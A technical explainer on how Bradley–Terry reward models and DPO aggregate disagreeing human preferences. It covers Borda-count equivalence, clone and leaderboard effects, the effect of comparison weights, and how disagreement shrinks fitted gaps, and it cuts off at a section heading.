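If the Bradley–Terry model is true, it is unsurprising that the fitted order matches the Borda order. The higher-scored of two options wins more than half of their direct comparisons and beats every other option more often than the lower-scored option does, so almost any sensible way of counting wins gives the same order. The theorem becomes informative when the model is false, because different counting methods can then give different orders, and the theorem shows which one the fitted order matches.

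Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem without assuming that the model is true, and credit it to *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009). Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) also applied Zermelo's method to voting, but combined it with a projection procedure to respect a majority principle. Under this principle, a group of options should come first if each option in it beats every option outside it. A Borda count alone can violate that principle.

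In machine learning, Rajkumar and Agarwal explored similar connections between preference learning and Borda counts in 2014. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite this work and note that it does not consider hidden context, which their own theorem includes. This is a small mathematical step, since the proof works for any p, but it matters in practice because developers who fit one reward model to pooled labels are applying a voting rule, even if they didn't mean to choose one.

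Known weaknesses of the Borda count then carry over, including the incentive to misreport. In the running example, the 60% group wants a to win, but b leads by 1.3 to 1.2. Suppose a fifth of that group, or 12% of the population, pretend to prefer c to b. Then b's total falls to 1.18 while a's stays at 1.2, so a comes first. An annotator who knew how the developers combine the labels could try the same thing.

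### Borda scores as average percentiles

Proposition 3.5 in the paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what takes the place of utility in the Borda score:

Borda(a) = Σ_k q_k · F_k(u_k(a)).

Here F_k(x) is the share of options whose utility for type k is below x, with options at x counting half. So F_k(u_k(a)) is option a's percentile in type k's ranking, and a's Borda score is the average of these percentiles over the population.

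The proof only changes the order of averaging. For one person, the percentile of a is the share of wins when a is compared with every option, including itself, with ties counted as half. Averaging over people turns each comparison into p(a,b), so the average percentile is the Borda score. In the running example, the 60% group ranks a above both other options, at a percentile of 2.5/3 = 0.83, and everyone else ranks it last, at 0.17. The average is 0.57.

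Average utility is the same formula without F_k, so the two differ only by F_k. If a person's utilities for the options roughly follow a normal distribution, F_k is S-shaped. Moving an option from the person's average to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile from 50 to 84. Moving it from two to three standard deviations above the average adds the same utility but raises its percentile only from 97.7 to 99.9.

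Suppose a fifth of people place one response three standard deviations above their average and everybody else places it 0.2 below. Its average utility is 0.44 standard deviations and its Borda score is 0.54. A blander response that everybody places 0.3 above average has a lower average utility, 0.30, but a higher Borda score, 0.62. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and mention the old complaint that it helps bland options against distinctive ones.

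It isn't obvious that extreme utilities should count in full, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that underweighting them can neglect a minority with a serious need, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The percentile also depends on the pool of options. If the pool contains many near-identical options, a tiny gain in utility can lift another option past all of them and raise its percentile a great deal.

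### A simulation with options between 0 and 1

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data. The options were the numbers from 0 to 1, and a hidden variable z was 0 or 1 with equal probability. Below 0.8, the utility of option a was a. From 0.8 upwards, it was 2a if z was 1 and 0 if z was 0. The average utility was therefore a for every option, so option 1 had the highest average utility.

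The Borda scores look quite different. An option below 0.8 beats every smaller option, and it also beats the options at 0.8 or above when z is 0, which is half the time. Those options make up a fifth of the pool, so its Borda score is a + 0.1. An option at 0.8 or above beats every smaller option when z is 1. When z is 0, it loses to everything below 0.8 and ties with the rest, so its Borda score is (a + 0.1)/2.

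The Borda score thus rises to 0.9 as the option approaches 0.8, drops to 0.45 at option 0.8, and then rises to only 0.55 at option 1. Option 1 has the highest average utility but the same Borda score as option 0.45.

The fitted utilities agreed closely with the Borda count and diverged from average utility. A second model, which gives each option a distribution of utilities instead of one number, assigned high variance to the options above 0.8, where z matters.

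The experiment is a fair check that the theorem still holds without the idealised assumptions of a finite list and unlimited data. But the researchers chose utilities that would make the Borda count and average utility differ, so the size of the difference in the experiment doesn't show how much they differ in real preference data.

### Why no other points system would do

The Borda count, with its evenly spaced points, is one of many positional scoring rules. These rules assign points to each place in a ranking, and a higher place never gets fewer points than a lower one. Plurality voting, for instance, gives one point for first place and none for the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only positional scoring rule, up to rescaling, whose ranking can be computed from pairwise shares.

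Two voters are enough to see why. Compare these two situations:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | b, a, c | c, a, b |
| After | a, b, c | c, b, a |

Both voters have swapped a and b, one moving a up and the other moving it down. Every pair is split evenly before and after, so a rule that uses only pairwise shares must give the same ranking both times. Let first, second and third place earn T, M and L points. Before the swap, a gets 2M points and b gets T + L. Afterwards, b gets 2M and a gets T + L. If 2M differed from T + L, the swap would reverse the order of a and b even though no pairwise share had changed. So M must be halfway between T and L.

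With more options, the same argument applies to any three neighbouring places if the rest of both rankings stays fixed. The points must therefore fall by equal steps, so the rule is a Borda count. Plurality fails the test because b has a first place before the swap and none afterwards.

Rules that don't assign points by position can also use pairwise shares. The Copeland rule, for example, ranks options by how many majority contests they win. *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences* (2018) studies rules whose outcome stays the same when two voters make opposite swaps of one pair, as in the table, and counts both Borda and Copeland among them. The Borda order therefore results from fitting anonymous pairwise data with the Bradley–Terry loss, not from the data alone.

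Changing the labels alone can make the fit match a different voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the individual votes on a pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Every p(a,b) then becomes 0 or 1, apart from ties, and an option's win total becomes the number of majority contests it wins. The theorem still holds, but the fitted order is now the Copeland order. In the running example, a wins two contests, b wins one and c wins none. Because a never loses, there are no finite scores without a penalty. With equal weights and an L2 penalty, the fit ranks a above b.

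## How does the choice of pairs to compare change the result?

Whoever collects the comparisons sets the comparison weights w by choosing which pairs people see. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the weights affect the precision of the fit but not its limit, because the true scores make every pair's KL divergence zero whatever the weights. Pukdee and colleagues state as a corollary of their theorem that the fit recovers the true choice probability for every pair that occurs in the data.

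When the model is false, the fit has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the weights determine how much each pair's error counts. Changing the weights can therefore change the scores, and even their order, while everyone's preferences stay the same.

### Comparing one pair more often

With equal weights, the fit in the running example puts b slightly above a. Suppose people now compare a with b k times as often as they compare either of them with c. The win-total conditions for a and b become

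k·σ(s(a) − s(b)) + σ(s(a) − s(c)) = 0.6k + 0.6

k·σ(s(b) − s(a)) + σ(s(b) − s(c)) = 0.4k + 0.9

If a and b have the same score, the two left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides must be equal too. That gives 0.2k = 0.3, or k = 1.5. For any larger k, the right-hand side for a is greater than the one for b, so the left-hand side for a must also be greater, which requires s(a) > s(b).

| k | Score of a | Score of b | Predicted share choosing a over b |
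|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 14% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.27 | 0.94 | 58% |
| Limit as k grows | 1.31 | 0.91 | 60% |

The score of c is 0 for every k. As k grows, the prediction for a over b approaches the true 60%, but the predictions for the other two pairs get worse. In the limit, each of those two is off by 19 percentage points, compared with 14 when all the weights are equal.

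### Drawing the two options at random

As the previous section showed, the fitted order matches the Borda order for a distribution D when both options in each comparison are independent draws from D. In the running example,

Borda(a) − Borda(b) = 0.1·D(a) + 0.1·D(b) − 0.3·D(c) = 0.1 − 0.4·D(c).

So option a leads only when c makes up less than a quarter of the draws. Option b can lead because it beats c 90% of the time, while a beats c only 60% of the time. The less often c is drawn, the less this advantage helps b.

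Adding exact copies of an option can change the ranking. Suppose there are three options, a, b and c, and we add copies of a. Every option, including each copy, is equally likely to be drawn, and people split evenly between a and its copies but treat them alike in every other comparison. With one copy, c makes up a quarter of the draws, and a and b tie with fitted scores of 0.85. With two copies, c makes up a fifth of the draws, and a comes first with 0.75 to b's 0.67. Merging the copies into one option does not undo this, because the merged option keeps all the comparisons that the copies took part in.

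A copy of b would produce the same tie, because it also reduces c's share to a quarter. People who want b to win would do better to add a copy of c, which triples b's lead in Borda score.

The calculation with k gives the same threshold in another form. With three options, any set of positive pair weights can be produced by some D. If people compare the pair (a, b) k times as often as each of the other two pairs, a, b and c must be drawn in the proportions k : k : 1. Then c makes up 1/(2k + 1) of the draws, which is less than a quarter when k is greater than 1.5.

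### Weights that no random draw produces

Four options have six pairs, and D has too few free values to match six arbitrary pair weights. When no D matches the weights, the fitted order may disagree with every Borda count of this kind.

Suppose we add to the running example an option x that everybody ranks directly below a. Options a and x both beat each of b and c 60% of the time, but a always beats x, so a has a higher Borda score than x for any D that gives all four options nonzero probability.

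Suppose people compare a only with c, x only with b, and b with c. Scores can match these three pairs exactly, with a 0.41 above c, x 0.41 above b, and b 2.20 above c. This puts x 2.20 above a, so the model predicts that 90% of people would choose x over a, when nobody would.

Leaving out pairs simplifies the example, but the result doesn't require it. If people compare all six pairs, but those three ten times as often as the others, x still scores about 0.6 above a. x stays ahead until the ratio falls to about five.

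The fit puts x first because it adjusts for the strength of the opposition. This makes sense in chess, where a player who wins half their games against grandmasters deserves a higher rating than one who wins half against beginners. Here, the fit treats b as a much stronger opponent than c because b wins nine in ten of their direct comparisons. But a and x are each as likely to beat b as to beat c, so the fit raises x's score for facing b even though b was no harder for x to beat.

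### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the score with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's new probability to its original probability. The training loss is otherwise the Bradley–Terry loss, so the result depends on D in the same way.

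Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that with unlimited data DPO ranks responses by their Borda scores against the distribution that supplied the alternatives. Here "ranks" refers to how much training raises each response's probability relative to the original model. They illustrate the consequence with two equally common types, who choose noisily according to these utilities:

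| Type | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Responses 1 and 2 are equally likely to be drawn. DPO favours response 2 over response 1 when response 3 makes up 2% of the draws, but favours response 1 when response 3 makes up 4%. More data would not remove this difference, and neither would better coverage, because every pair already occurs.

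The switch in this example happens at about 3.7%, but at both 2% and 4% the Borda scores of the two leading responses differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A model trained on either dataset would give the two responses almost the same score.

Shirali and colleagues also use a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for the four possible answers in three political groups, then computed Borda scores. When all four answers were equally likely to be the competitor, the third answer on the scale had the highest score. Moving a fifth of the probability between answers was enough to change which one scored highest. The respondents never compared pairs of answers, so the result depends on the model that converted their answers into utilities. Still, it suggests that the order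 can change with utilities estimated from survey data, not only with invented ones.

### Clones and near-clones

In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a duplicate of a candidate doesn't change the outcome. The Borda count isn't, as the copies of a showed. This matters for language models because their responses to one prompt tend to cluster. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same answer may appear in many paraphrases, and that the number of paraphrases reflects how the developers sampled and filtered responses as much as what people want.

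Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore define robustness to approximate clones. They represent responses as points in space, with similar responses close together. A method is robust if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly the same score and makes the change in every existing score arbitrarily small. They prove that the standard fit with an L2 penalty is not robust.

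The remedy gives each response a weight v equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. For three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. We then add a fourth response at (0.9, 1), nearly identical to the one at (1,1).

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
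| (1,0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9,1) | – | 0.395 |

The clone takes over most of the weight of the response it resembles, and the other weights change little. Together the two similar responses have a weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original alone. This increase approaches zero as the clone becomes more similar to the original.

Procaccia and colleagues then multiply the loss for each pair by v(a)·v(b). This has the same effect as drawing competitors from v, so the fitted order matches a Borda count with v in place of D. They also multiply each option's penalty by its weight, which stops the penalty from changing this order. In the running example, a and its exact copy would share a's original weight, so b would stay in front.

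The proof assumes that each person's utility changes smoothly across responses, so neighbouring responses have similar utilities. It also assumes that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair.

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on responses to the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average score at first, but those about art did once the researchers added near-clones. With the weighted loss, adding the near-clones barely changed the averages. The method worked even though each description took part in only one comparison, which doesn't meet the assumption of the proof. The researchers caution that this case doesn't show how common harmful clones are in practice.

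#### What counts as close

The weights depend on how developers turn text into points and measure distance, and on which region of space they include. Halpern and colleagues say the guarantee holds relative to a fixed geometry. Developers no longer have to detect duplicates, but they have to specify when two responses count as similar.

That specification affects the scores even when there are no clones. A response far from all the others gets a large weight because it represents a large region, even if hardly any language model would produce anything else in that region. Two responses that differ by a single "not" may also lie close together even though people feel very differently about them, which would make the assumption that utilities change smoothly less plausible.

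### Added models on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards are a good place to look for these effects because developers choose which models to enter. Two papers from 2026 study the effect of entering additional models, using data from Arena (formerly LMArena), a leaderboard that ranks language models by Bradley–Terry scores.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a public dataset of over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they searched for the other model whose duplication would help it most, then added up to ten copies of that other model and its results. The largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and rises of one to seven places were typical. These copies help for the same reason that copies of c helped b. A model benefits when the pool contains more opponents that it beats unusually often compared with its rivals.

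They also looked for the effect among models already on the leaderboard. Leaving out one family of models, such as all the Claude models, changed the order of the rest. The largest shifts were one to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some of these shifts but not all.

The copies in the first experiment repeated the original's recorded results, including any due to luck. Some of the 15 places may therefore come from amplified chance, and the experiment does not separate this from stable differences in which models beat which. Fleisig and colleagues ran no tests on the live leaderboard, but they expect that moving a model on Arena's main text ranking, which has over five million votes, would take many more additions.

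As a defence, they tested a weighting that gives more influence to wins by models near the top of the ranking. It cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8 but increased the average rise from 2.74 places to 2.81.

#### Clones as extra lottery tickets

Entering clones of a model can help its developer even when all voters agree. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true and that each pair gets a limited number of votes. Two identical models then receive different scores by chance, and a developer who cares about its best placing benefits from the higher score. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters two copies instead, its chance rises to 2 in 11, or about 18%.

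Hays and colleagues simulated new votes, treating Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the true scores. In the simulation, some models rose seven or more places when their developer added a single clone. The gains were larger in categories with about 30 votes or fewer per pair, and for models whose scores were close to those of several others.

One proposed rule requires each developer to rank its own models. The leaderboard then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. A developer that submits two copies of a model must rank one first without knowing which will score higher by chance, so the second copy brings almost no advantage once there are enough votes and models.

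More votes per pair would also remove this advantage, because identical models would converge to identical scores. Neither remedy would help in the running example, where a and its two copies all have the same score with unlimited data. Taking the lowest of the three scores therefore changes nothing, and a still overtakes b.

### Reweighting to a chosen target

The weights affect a misspecified fit, so an analyst can choose them deliberately. If the scores should describe how options do against competitors drawn from a distribution D, such as the responses users will see, the analyst multiplies the loss of each comparison between a and b by D(a)·D(b)/w(a,b), the target weight divided by the actual weight. The fit then converges to the scores that independent draws from D would have given, which rank the options in the Borda order for D. If people compared a with b three times as often as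 the other pairs, giving each of those comparisons a weight of one third restores the equal-weight scores of 1.03 and 1.17.

Reweighting can make the fitted scores noisier. If a pair makes up 1% of the data but a third of the target, each of its comparisons counts about 33 times, which also magnifies the chance variation in its few answers. The analyst still has to choose D. The options may rank differently against a pool of typical responses than against a pool of good ones, and no amount of preference data can determine which pool is right.

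#### Pairs that nobody compares

When w(a,b) is zero, the ratio is undefined and reweighting cannot correct for the missing comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, this may not matter, because the scores can link two options through comparisons with others. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) analyses how accurate such fits are when each item is compared with only some of the others. But its results assume that the model holds, and that assumption is what allows unobserved pairs to be inferred from observed ones.

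Suppose that, in the running example, nobody compares a with b. The fit then matches both remaining pairs exactly and puts b far above a, as in the k = 0 row of the first table. If everybody has a consistent ranking, then 60% preferring a to c and 90% preferring b to c is compatible with any share from 0% to 70% preferring a to b. With equal target weights, a has the higher Borda score if that share is above 65%, and b does if it is below. The data therefore can't determine the Borda order, even though the wide gap between the fitted scores makes it look settled.

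Reward models are usually trained on data in which most pairs are missing. A typical response appears in a single comparison, so the network's predictions for all the others depend on what it has learned from similar text. Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure called connectivity for how well the compared pairs cover the responses of interest. For any two scoring functions that the network could represent, they divide how much the predicted gaps differ on the compared pairs by how much the scores differ on the responses of interest. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio. When it is near zero, two functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still score the responses of interest differently.

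They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 78.4% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, both focused on safety, produced the least accurate models. SHP had the highest connectivity but came second in accuracy, which the paper attributes to its smaller score gaps. The four datasets also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of connectivity. The test labels came from another reward model, so the accuracies measure agreement with a single scorer rather than with people who disagree.

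## Why do fitted gaps shrink when people disagree?

With only two options, a and b, the model has no other pairs to fit, so it exactly reproduces the share of people who choose a. The fitted gap is the log-odds of that share, which can still be far smaller than the average utility gap.

Suppose people choose noisily. A person whose utility gap is g = u(a) − u(b) chooses a with probability σ(g), which means that the person's own log-odds are g. Averaging the log-odds over the population would therefore give the average utility gap. But anonymous data contain only the average of the probabilities, p = E[σ(g)], and the fit takes the log-odds afterwards:

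ŝ = ln(p/(1 − p)).

If half the population has a gap of 3 and the other half has a gap of −1, the average gap is 1. The first half choose option a 95% of the time and the second half choose it 27% of the time, so a gets 61% of all choices and the fitted gap is 0.45. If everyone had a gap of 1, a would get 73% of choices and the fitted gap would be 1. Disagreement lowers the share because σ flattens out near the top. Raising a gap from 1 to 3 adds 22 percentage points, while lowering it from 1 to −1 removes 46. When the fitted gap shrinks below the average utility gap in this way, it is called attenuation.

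### The formula for an even split

More generally, let half the population have gap μ + τ and half μ − τ. Since 2σ(t) − 1 = tanh(t/2), averaging the two groups' probabilities gives

tanh(ŝ/2) = ½ tanh((μ + τ)/2) + ½ tanh((μ − τ)/2).

The identity tanh x + tanh y = sinh(x + y)/(cosh x cosh y), together with 2 cosh x cosh y = cosh(x + y) + cosh(x − y), turns this into

tanh(ŝ/2) = sinh μ / (cosh μ + cosh τ).

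When τ is 0, the right-hand side is tanh(μ/2) and the fitted gap is μ. As τ grows, only cosh τ changes, so for positive μ the right-hand side falls but never reaches 0. The fitted gap therefore stays positive but drops below μ. With μ = 1, the fitted gap is 0.45 at τ = 2 and 0.08 at τ = 4.

Even when τ stays the same, the proportion lost depends on the size of the average gap. At τ = 2, an average gap of 1 shrinks by more than half, but an average gap of 5 shrinks by only about a quarter, to 3.70.

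The result extends to any distribution of gaps that is symmetric about μ, because we can match each person at μ + τ with another at μ − τ. For positive μ, the two people in each pair choose a with an average probability above 50% and no higher than σ(μ). The whole population's share of choices for a is an average over these pairs, so it lies in the same range, and the fitted gap lies between 0 and μ. It equals μ only if everybody's gap is μ.

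*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves the result about the sign of the fitted gap. It assumes that each option's utility is symmetric about its mean, which isn't quite enough, because the result needs the gap between the two utilities to be symmetric. Suppose three equally common types of people give *a* the utilities −0.95, 0.05 and 1.05, and give *b* the utilities 0, 1 and −1. Both sets are symmetric, and *a* has the higher mean. But the gaps, *a*'s utility minus *b*'s, are −0.95, −0.95 and 2.05, so only 48% of choices go to *a* and a model fitted to those choices scores *b* higher.

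### Disagreement as extra noise

Statisticians knew about attenuation long before anyone trained a reward model. They found it in regressions with a yes-or-no outcome that leave out a relevant variable, even one unrelated to the variables included. In preference data, the missing variable is who made the choice. *Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer, 2006) retraces an argument that Yatchew and Griliches published in 1985.

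In the Bradley–Terry model, it is as if a person chooses a whenever the utility gap plus a random error is positive. The error follows a logistic distribution with variance π²/3, or about 3.29. The model has to fix this variance, because doubling all the gaps and all the errors would leave every choice unchanged. Now let the gaps themselves vary between people with variance τ². For a randomly drawn person, the total deviation from μ has variance 3.29 + τ². The model has no setting for wider errors, so the extra variance shows up as a smaller gap:

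ŝ ≈ μ/√(1 + τ²/3.29) = μ/√(1 + 0.304τ²).

A formula of this kind is exact for the probit model, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve, when the gaps are normally distributed. The probit model's errors are normal with variance 1, and adding normally distributed gaps to them gives another normal variable. The formula is an approximation for the Bradley–Terry model because the sum of a logistic variable and a normal one is not logistic. Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988) used a constant of 0.346, which follows the logistic curve more closely than 0.304.

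The table gives the fitted gap when the average gap is 1.

| Standard deviation of gaps (τ) | Even split | Normal distribution | Approximation (0.304) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

With the larger constant, the approximations become 0.86, 0.65 and 0.39. These are accurate enough for most purposes if the gaps are roughly normal, but not if people form two camps. At τ = 4, each person in the even split has a gap of either 5 or −3 and nearly always makes the same choice. With normally distributed gaps, about a fifth of people are within 1 of indifference, and the average gap still visibly affects their choices.

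Cramer tested the approximation by simulation. He generated 100 samples of 3,000 yes-or-no outcomes that depended on two unrelated variables, then left one variable out of the regression. The omitted variable had the same variance as the logistic errors, so the formula predicts that the other variable's coefficient falls from 1 to about 0.70. It fell to 0.66 when the omitted variable was normal, and to between 0.68 and 0.70 for four other distributions, two of them skewed. The approximation was least accurate when the omitted variable took two values equally often, and the coefficient fell to 0.61.

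Cramer concludes that the shape of the omitted variable's distribution seldom matters much in applied work. He treats an even two-way split as an extreme case, but it is plausible in preference data, since people may well divide into two camps over a political answer.

#### How large the effect might be

When people differ only a little, the fitted gap is approximately μ − (τ²/2)·tanh(μ/2), where μ is the mean of their individual gaps and τ² is the variance, whatever the shape of the distribution. The shrinkage therefore grows with the variance.

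A simulated panel gives a rough idea of how much disagreement shrinks the fitted gap. Aouad and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini imitate 200 survey respondents and state how likely each would be to prefer one of two chatbot answers. On average, two random personas' probabilities for the same question differed by 10 percentage points. If a pair of answers splits the population 70 to 30, disagreement of that size would shrink the gap by only about 4%. However, the simulation probably made the 200 people more alike than they really are, because one model imitated them all from survey summaries. The personas also differed much more than the average on some questions.

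### Population averages and individual effects

Medical statisticians found the same shrinkage in clinical trials. Suppose a drug adds 1 to every patient's log-odds of recovery. Without it, half the patients have log-odds of 2 and the other half −2, so 50% recover. With it, their log-odds are 3 and −1, and 61% recover. The log-odds of the overall recovery rate rise by only 0.45 rather than 1.

Randomisation doesn't help, because the two arms of the trial can be perfectly balanced and still give 0.45. Gail and colleagues were among the first to point this out, in 1984. *A Geometric Approach to Assess Bias Due to Omitted Covariates* shows that the direction of the bias depends on the geometry of the link function, which connects probabilities to scores. If probability rose in a straight line with the score, averaging would cause no bias.

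Whether 0.45 is biased depends on what it is meant to estimate. It is correct as a population-average effect, the change in the log-odds of the overall recovery rate, but it is less than half the drug's true effect on one patient's log-odds. Likewise, the fitted gap of 0.45 between two responses correctly predicts that 61% of choices go to a, and it is wrong only if read as the average utility gap.

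In Cramer's simulations, omitting the normal variable cut the remaining variable's coefficient by a third, but the average effect of a small change in that variable on the probability of a "yes" was 0.129 before and after. The smaller coefficient reduces the effect of such a change, but it also pulls the predicted probabilities towards 50%, where a given change in the score has more effect, and the two cancel. Wooldridge proved a similar result for the probit model in 2002. Attenuated scores can therefore still predict well how the population's choices respond, provided that nobody treats a unit of score as a unit of individual utility.

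### When disagreement is lopsided

Attenuation depends on the disagreement being roughly symmetric. If 70% of people have a gap of +1 and 30% have a gap of −3, the average gap is −0.2. The first group chooses *a* 73% of the time and the second 5%, so *a* receives 52.6% of the choices and the fitted gap is about +0.10, which has the opposite sign from the average.

Aouad and colleagues use a similar example and then make the minority's preference stronger. If the 30% had a gap of −100 instead of −3, the average would be −29.3, but the fitted gap would still be positive, at +0.05. The minority already choose b almost every time at −3, so a stronger preference hardly changes their choices.

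The fitted gap can also be larger than the average gap. If 90% of people have a gap of +1 and 10% have a gap of −8, the average is 0.1 but the fitted gap is about 0.65. Once the minority almost always choose the other option, stronger dislike barely changes the data, and therefore the fitted gap, but it continues to lower the average.

In general, if type k makes up a share q_k of the population and its gap g_k rises by a small amount, the fitted gap rises by

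q_k · σ(g_k)(1 − σ(g_k)) / (p(1 − p))

times that amount. The product σ(g_k)(1 − σ(g_k)) is the variance of a type-k person's choice. It is 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.045 at a gap of −3, so in the 70/30 example a small change in one person's utilities counts more than four times as much if that person belongs to the majority. Aouad and colleagues remark that the standard fit amplifies uncertain users and discounts confident ones. Confident people still count, since their choices enter p like anyone else's, but the strength of their preference beyond a certain point does not.

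#### People who never waver

If people always choose the option with the higher utility, the strength of their preferences has no effect on the fitted gap. When 60% prefer a and 40% prefer b, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, however strongly they feel.

As noisy choosers' preferences become stronger, the fitted gap approaches the same limit. Suppose 60% of people have a gap of g and 40% have a gap of −g, so the average gap is g/5. At g = 1, the average is 0.2 and the fitted gap is 0.19. At g = 5, the average is 1 but the fitted gap is only 0.40.

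If each person always makes the same choice, it makes little sense to ask how much the gap has shrunk. Noisy choices fix the unit of utility, because a gap of 1 means that a person chooses option *a* 73% of the time. Without noise the unit is arbitrary, so the fitted gap of 0.41 is smaller than the average utility gap in some units and larger in others.

### More than two options

With more than two options, the fitted gap between any pair also depends on comparisons with the other options. Suppose people compare each pair of three answers equally often. Everyone values a plain answer at 0 and a thorough one at 2. Half the population values a joking answer at 6 and the other half values it at −2, so its average value is also 2.

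| Pair | Average utility gap | Log-odds of population's choices | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough over plain | 2 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Joking over plain | 2 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Thorough over joking | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

The contested gap shrinks by 64% and the agreed one by 41%. Multiplying all the scores by 1.7 would restore the thorough answer's lead of 2 over the plain one but leave the joking answer's lead at about 1.2. No multiplier can restore both leads, because the thorough and joking answers have equal average utility but unequal scores. Polarising responses therefore score lower than agreed ones with the same average utility, which Halpern and colleagues describe as a feature of Borda counts.

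Everyone agrees about the thorough answer, but it still loses some of its fitted lead over the plain answer. It beats the plain answer easily but only ties with the joking answer, which barely beats the plain one, and the fitted scores have to balance all three results. If almost all the answers in the pool were plain, the fitted leads over a plain answer would be close to 2.00 for the thorough answer and 0.23 for the joking one.

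Gaps do not always shrink more for pairs that people disagree about more. In the first section's noisy version of the running example, the average utility gaps are 0.11 for b over a, 0.77 for a over c and 0.88 for b over c. With equal weights, the fitted gaps are 0.09, 0.63 and 0.72. Each is about 18% smaller, although people are far more divided over a than over the choice between b and c. The gaps shrink by the same proportion because all three types assign the same three equally spaced utilities in different orders, so an option's win total rises linearly with its average utility. There is no reason to expect real utilities to be so regular.

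### Indifference or division?

A fitted gap near zero may mean that hardly anyone cares which option they get, or that two camps of similar size have strong, opposite preferences. The table compares pairs of populations of noisy choosers, where both populations in a pair have the same fitted gap. The last column gives the chance that a randomly drawn person would answer the same question the same way twice, assuming their first answer doesn't influence their second.

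| Population | Average utility gap | Share choosing a | Fitted gap | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Half at +5, half at −5 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 99% |
| Everyone at +0.10 | +0.10 | 52.6% | 0.10 | 50% |
| 70% at +1, 30% at −3 | −0.20 | 52.6% | 0.10 | 70% |

If each person answers once, the populations in the first two rows produce exactly the same data, and so do those in the last two, up to rounding. Neither more people nor a different loss function would distinguish the populations within each pair. The average utility gaps in the last two rows have opposite signs.

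*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) analyses how many times each person has to compare the same pair before the average utilities can be ranked. One of its methods uses the repeated answers to estimate each person's gap separately, then averages the estimates. If a person answers d times and chooses a on w of those occasions, the estimate is H(w) − H(d − w), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

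Unlike the log-odds of w/d, this estimate stays finite when a person gives the same answer every time. For someone who chooses a with probability p, its expected value is the sum of (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k for k from 1 to d. These are the first d terms of an infinite series for the person's log-odds, so the error shrinks as d grows. When half the population is at +3 and half at −1, so the true average is 1, the average estimate is expected to be 0.22 with one answer per person, 0.54 with five, 0.73 with ten and 0.89 with twenty.

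No fixed number of repetitions is enough to find the sign of the average utility gap in every population. With d answers per person, the data determine the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ, but two populations can share all of these and have average gaps with opposite signs. If nobody's gap exceeds a known limit, the average gaps whose sign can't be determined shrink exponentially as d grows. Aiyer and Shao prove that the necessary number of repetitions therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility to be detected. A cruder method, which clips each person's estimated gap to the allowed range before averaging, can require a number of repetitions that grows with 1/Δ².

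Existing datasets seldom contain such repetitions. Aiyer and Shao point out that the Arena leaderboard's data from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all questions. Their analysis also requires a person's repeated answers to be independent once the utilities are fixed. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it to be consistent, and an indifferent population would then look divided.

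## When does the fitted order contradict the majority?

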